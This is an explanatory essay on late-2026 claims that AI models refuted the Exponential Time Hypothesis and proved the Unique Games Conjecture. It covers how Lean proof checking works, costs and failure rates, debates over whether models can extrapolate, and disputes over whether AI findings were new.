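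### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

A 3-SAT problem is a list of conditions on variables that can each be true or false. Each condition, or clause, joins up to three requirements with "or":

- a or b or not c
- not a or c
- not b or not c

The task is to find values that satisfy every clause. Here, setting b to true and the other two variables to false works. With n variables there are 2^n combinations to try, so each extra variable doubles the number.

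Researchers found better methods long ago, and the best took about 1.31^n steps, which is roughly 2^(0.39n). In 1999, Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed a limit on such improvements. Their Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH) is that for some constant ε greater than zero, no method can solve every 3-SAT problem in O(2^(εn)) steps, where the O allows for a constant factor. Under ETH, someone might lower the 0.39 to 0.1 or 0.001, but could not bring it arbitrarily close to zero. Hundreds of papers assumed ETH to show that other problems are hard.

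On 26 October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each released an algorithm that disproves the hypothesis. Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, give the running time of both as

2^(O(n log log n / √(log n)))

The exponent still grows, but it becomes an ever smaller fraction of n, so for any positive ε the algorithm takes fewer than 2^(εn) steps once n is large enough. It also counts the solutions, which is harder than deciding whether one exists. It is still much slower than a polynomial-time method, so it doesn't settle whether P equals NP.

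Anthropic says an internal Claude model found the core algorithm on 16 October with no human input, according to Tamindir's *Yapay Zekanın 27 Yıllık Bilgisayar Bilimi Hipotezini Çürüttüğü İddia Edildi* (2026). OpenAI gives the same date for its own model's proof. Anthropic's phrase "core algorithm" leaves open how much people helped with the rest of the paper. At OpenAI, three people spent ten days making the proof readable, according to Geekweek's *Sztuczna inteligencja obaliła słynną hipotezę. Matematycy łapią się za głowy*.

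Neither model could have copied a published answer, and most of the text about ETH in their training data treated it as true. Models given the altered riddles, by contrast, often repeated the familiar answer even when the question had changed. Some experts did doubt ETH. Ryan Williams of MIT, a prominent sceptic, told AFP he felt "vindicated" (*Shock, vindication, regret*, The Standard, 2026).

### How Anthropic's algorithm works

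Majdoddin (2026) explains in *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* that the algorithm first turns the counting problem into a "clique sum". This sum is defined on a network of K nodes, each connected to all the others. Every connection carries a string of bits, and every node has a table that gives a number for each combination of bits on its connections. The clique sum is found by multiplying the numbers from all the tables for one setting of the bits, then adding up these products over every possible setting.

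One way to put a 3-SAT problem in this form is to divide the clauses among the nodes. The bits are the values of the variables that nodes share, and a table entry is 1 if the values satisfy that node's clauses and 0 if they don't. A product is 1 only when the values satisfy every clause, so the total is the number of solutions.

The algorithm takes a set of requirements, each that two nodes agree on the bits between them, and rewrites it as a sum of positive and negative terms. It does this because going through every setting would save no computation. Each term takes little computation if the algorithm handles the nodes in an order that suits that term. The algorithm then merges groups of nodes and repeats the process on the smaller network.

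Each extra level of this process squares the number of nodes and multiplies the exponent, measured per bit, by about 0.71. Two levels therefore halve the exponent but raise the number of nodes to the fourth power. If the process starts with 2^10 nodes, halving the exponent once would take 2^40 nodes, twice 2^160, and three times 2^640.

That growth makes the algorithm useless in practice. Majdoddin, who did the work with Claude models, calculated how many variables a problem needs before Anthropic's proved bound beats the best earlier methods. For general 3-SAT, the estimate was about 2^(2.2 × 10^12) variables, and improvements to the algorithm lowered it to 2^(8.6 × 10^9). For comparison, the observable universe has about 2^266 atoms. Majdoddin also proved that a broad class of similar algorithms can't beat the earlier methods below about 2^6000 variables, whatever their constants.

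Much of the theory built on ETH needs only small changes. Brunner and colleagues propose replacing ETH with a weaker hypothesis from 1990, which is consistent with the new algorithms and rules out running times such as 2^(n^0.99). For example, for 3-SAT problems whose diagrams have no crossing lines, ETH ruled out any exponent that grows more slowly than √n, and the weaker hypothesis still rules out an exponent of n^0.49.

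### The Unique Games Conjecture

OpenAI's proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, released on 6 October 2026, is better evidence of a new idea. In a unique game, each variable gets a label from a fixed set, and each constraint links two variables so that the label of one determines the label of the other. Suppose the labels are 0 to 4, counting restarts at 0 after 4, and the constraints are:

- y = x + 1
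- z = y + 2
- x = z + 2

Any label for x works, because going around the loop adds 5, which returns to the starting label. If the last constraint were x = z + 3, at most two of the three could hold at once.

If some labels satisfy every constraint, they are easy to find by trying each label for one variable and following the constraints. The problem becomes difficult when a few constraints must fail. Subhash Khot conjectured that, with enough possible labels, it is NP-hard to distinguish games in which 99% of the constraints can hold from games in which at most 1% can. He conjectured the same for any percentages closer to 100 and 0. A problem is NP-hard if it is at least as hard as every problem whose solutions are quick to check, including 3-SAT.

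The result shows that many existing approximation methods are as good as they can be, unless P equals NP. One example is a method for dividing a network into two groups with as many links as possible between them. It always gets at least 87.8% of the best possible number, and the proof means that guaranteeing any higher share is NP-hard.

Proving the conjecture requires turning a problem already known to be hard into a unique game. A real solution to the original problem must satisfy almost all of the game's constraints, and if there is no real solution, no assignment of labels may satisfy more than a few. *What the Machine Invented* (Xie, 2026) identifies the central new device as a "latent alphabet gadget", which represents labels as points in a much larger space and uses a nonlinear rule to read them off. The proof then adds random noise to the points. The noise rarely changes the label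 that a real solution gives, but any sufficiently varied family of linear functions detects it. This lets the proof use an existing theorem unchanged.

Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the conjecture for years, said that the construction in the proof is completely new, according to Scott Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (2026). Xie also rated the construction as new, meaning that a search found no precedent, although its parts are classical. Xie's ratings are provisional because they come from AI readings of the proofs and limited literature searches. Moshkovitz's opinion is stronger evidence because an expert who has spent years on a problem knows what others have tried.

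Many of the other proofs in OpenAI's release look more like new combinations of known methods. Xie describes a number theory proof that relies on a 2009 theorem about logic circuits. Thomas Bloom, a mathematician who reviewed an earlier OpenAI result, attributed its success to great patience and knowledge of a vast range of techniques (quoted by Marcus in *Checking the math behind OpenAI and Anthropic's latest headlines*).

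Combining familiar ideas in a new way still counts as extrapolation. The small models trained on letter puzzles couldn't combine two familiar operations if they hadn't seen that pair together. Finding that a theorem about circuits solves a problem about numbers is much harder, because the problem contains no hint that the theorem applies.

### What a proof checker does

Lean is a programming language in which people or models write mathematical statements and proofs. A very small example is the statement that a + b equals b + a for whole numbers:

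```lean
theorem swap (a b : Nat) : a + b = b + a :=
  Nat.add_comm a b
```

The first line states the theorem, and the second proves it using a fact Lean has already checked. Lean would reject the proof if the statement were a + b = a. Every step has to follow from earlier results or basic axioms by fixed rules. A proof that passes covers all whole numbers, whereas hidden tests for code try only some inputs.

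A checker makes a model useful even if most of the model's attempts fail. If one attempt in 1,000 is a correct proof and the checker accepts every correct proof, the reliability of the accepted results depends on how many wrong attempts the checker also accepts.

| Wrong attempts that the checker accepts | Accepted results that are wrong |
|---|---|
| 20% | 99.5% |
| 1% | 91% |
| 0.01% | 9% |
| 0.0001% | 0.1% |

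If each attempt independently had a 1 in 1,000 chance of being correct, 1,000 attempts would have a 63% chance of including a correct proof, and 5,000 would have a 99% chance. But if the checker let through 1% of wrong attempts, most of the proofs it accepted would be wrong. Lean should let through far fewer because a small, carefully examined core program checks every step. With a proof checker, a correct proof has to appear only once, whereas voting worked reliably on the Tower of Hanoi only because the right move was usually the most common answer.

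Lean doesn't check whether the formal statement means what the paper claims, so a correct proof of the wrong statement would pass. Stefan Szeider of the Vienna University of Technology made this point about the ETH refutation, according to Tamindir. Root.cz's *OpenAI zveřejnila důkaz vyvracející hypotézu exponenciálního času* explains that OpenAI's formal version proves a slightly weaker bound than its paper, but one that is still strong enough to disprove the hypothesis. People therefore have to read the formal statement and its definitions, which is usually far less work than checking the proof.

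The checker could also contain errors. When Anthropic published a proof of Valiant's conjecture, another open problem, it had a second, independently written program check the proof, according to NDTV's *Claude Claims Breakthrough In 47-Year-Old Math Problem*.

Most of the 722 manuscripts that OpenAI released on 6 October had no Lean proof. OpenAI soon withdrew three, all of which lacked one. This is weak evidence that Lean prevents errors, because there were only three withdrawals and most of the manuscripts had no Lean proof anyway.

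### Failed attempts and cost

*New Math from OpenAI* (thezvi, 2026) reports that OpenAI had its model try about 4,000 problems for the October release and published results in 372 families. If each family corresponds to one problem, the model succeeded on about 9% of the problems. It mostly worked from a single prompt and used an average of three hours of computing per solution found. That average excludes time spent on failures, and it can't be converted into a price because the number of chips is unknown.

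In August, OpenAI published ten results that each cost under $2,000, but Willison (2026) notes in *1st August 2026* that the company didn't disclose how many other problems it had tried. If it had tried a hundred, the real cost per success could have been about ten times as high.

Anthropic gives a rare count of failed ideas from work on the Riemann zeta function, also in August. About 60 copies of Claude wrote 31 million tokens, and 650 ideas failed before the model found a new result. A person supervised the work but mostly sent messages such as "keep going".

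Writing a proof that Lean can check may take more work than finding the idea. In September, Anthropic announced that dozens of Claude agents had formalized Fermat's Last Theorem, which mathematicians had proved in the 1990s. The agents took 11 days and used about six billion tokens, and their proof has 13 million lines. They had to formalize a lot of background mathematics first, so a proof in a field where more of the background is already formalized could take much less work.

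News reports on the refutations of the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH) give dates but not costs or the number of failed attempts. More details may become public. Enter.co's *OpenAI dice que su IA refutó la Hipótesis del Tiempo Exponencial* reports that the outside experts reviewing OpenAI's proof asked for all the raw data and that the company agreed to publish it.

Without such numbers, the proofs show what models can do but not how often they succeed. The published results leave out the failures, so a user with one new problem and no proof checker can't expect models to be as reliable as those results suggest.

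### The Novelty Horizon

Kimuya, Mwadulo and Kinyua (2026), in *The Novelty Horizon, H_N*, argue that language models can't extrapolate beyond their training data and therefore can't make discoveries of this kind. They place a task beyond a model's "novelty horizon" if it requires any of the following:

- going outside the convex hull of the training data
- reasoning about causes that the model's learned correlations don't capture
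- information from after the training data ends

Their argument rests on the premise that a language model only recognizes statistical patterns, so it can interpolate but not extrapolate. They say this limit is built into models that write one token at a time, and that better prompts can't remove it. If they are right, making the model larger shouldn't remove it either.

Their evidence comes from an experiment in which they short-circuited a circuit with voltage-limiting diodes and measured the voltage and current. They also asked a language model to write a program that produces data for this experiment, first giving it only basic details of the circuit and then the full procedure.

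The model's data were unrealistic. In real measurements, voltage and current each contain their own noise, so they never fit a formula exactly. The typical mismatch in resistance was about 0.006 ohms in the experiment but 5 × 10^−17 ohms in the generated data, which is the size of a computer's rounding error. With the full procedure, the model's data also contained far too many extreme values. All its voltages stayed below 0.3 volts, where the circuit behaves normally, so they missed the unusual behavior the experiment studied.

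The voltage error is a real failure of physical reasoning. The lack of a mismatch is weaker evidence, because a program that calculates one quantity from another will make them fit. A physicist who wrote a quick simulation might get the same result. Nobody can work out the exact noise of a particular sensor without measuring it. Kimuya and colleagues also didn't compare the model with people asked to invent the same data. The experiment is a useful warning that generated data are no substitute for measurements, but it doesn't show that a model can't discover anything.

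The proofs contradict the premise that models can only interpolate, at least in any sense that would rule out discovery. Balestriero and colleagues showed that almost everything falls outside the convex hull of the training data, even ordinary photographs that networks label correctly. If extrapolation instead means solving problems unlike those in the training data, then refuting ETH or finding a new construction for unique games should count.

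Kimuya and colleagues can't defend their conclusion by saying that the proofs lie inside the horizon because the proofs build on known mathematics. Human proofs do too, so a horizon that wide would leave plenty of room for discovery, and they say that new discovery requires going past the horizon.

The other two conditions are largely unaffected. A proof needs no knowledge of physical causes, so success in mathematics doesn't show that a model can predict how a new circuit will behave. Theorems follow from axioms that were already available, but a model can't work out what happened last week by reasoning alone, though it can look that up with a search tool.

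Kimuya and colleagues recommend combining language models with systems that follow explicit rules, and a model that uses Lean is one such combination. The ETH proof still counts against their claim about language models alone, because a proof checker only accepts or rejects what it receives, so the idea had to come from the model. OpenAI also says that its model found the proof a day before the Lean check was complete.

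### Research without a checker

Models do worse at research when their answers can't be graded automatically. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), Epoch AI gave six recent models tasks from its own work and graded the results by hand. On every task, all six fell short of the standard Epoch expects of its employees. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% against that standard, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, although the two score about the same on Epoch's index of benchmarks.

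On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to identify the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people. This preference would make it hard for a model to improve its work on its own. In mathematics, a model can try 650 ideas and discard the ones that fail, but writing 650 reports doesn't help if it can't tell which is best.

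The lack of a checker may not be the only reason for the difference. The famous proofs came from internal models that the companies hadn't released, which may be stronger than the models Epoch tested. The mathematical results are also a selection of successes, while Epoch counted every task. A 9% success rate is extraordinary on famous open problems but would be far too low for an employee's assignments. Two Claude models did reach the level of a contractor when analysing a data centre, so models can sometimes do work that has no automatic checker.

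### Telling a new finding from a known one

A proof checker can show that a result is correct, but not that it is new. In October 2025, an OpenAI manager claimed that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The model had found solutions that other people had already published, according to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*. Bloom, who runs the website listing the problems, had marked them as open only because he didn't know of a solution. Xie found cases of "rediscovery without citation" among the 2026 proofs as well.

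The question is harder to answer in biology, where a large share of current work may be unpublished. In September 2026, Anthropic said that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system resembling CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that scientists use to edit genes. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, called it "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude, according to CNN's *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (October 2026).

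The agents could have found the system independently, since they were searching databases that contained the evidence. The team's conversations could have entered the training data, but Anthropic told The New York Times that it didn't train Claude on user transcripts and that its biology team can't see them. Mestre didn't allege deliberate copying and thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested. Outsiders can't easily tell which explanation is right without the full record of the search and the training data. Even a complete search of published papers would have missed the Copenhagen work.

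As of early October, no one knew what the enzyme system does, either. Finding out requires laboratory experiments, which are much slower than running Lean.

When OpenAI announced a solution to a famous problem about the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster alleged that the company had started working on the problem after learning of a method that he and Alpöge were using. Scientific American reports that OpenAI denied this. The Lean check is good evidence that the proof is correct, but it can't show where the method came from.

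The ETH refutation and the Unique Games proof are stronger evidence of extrapolation than the enzyme system. Both problems were famous enough that a published solution would have been widely known, and the result or the method surprised the experts closest to them. The enzyme system may still turn out to be an independent discovery too.
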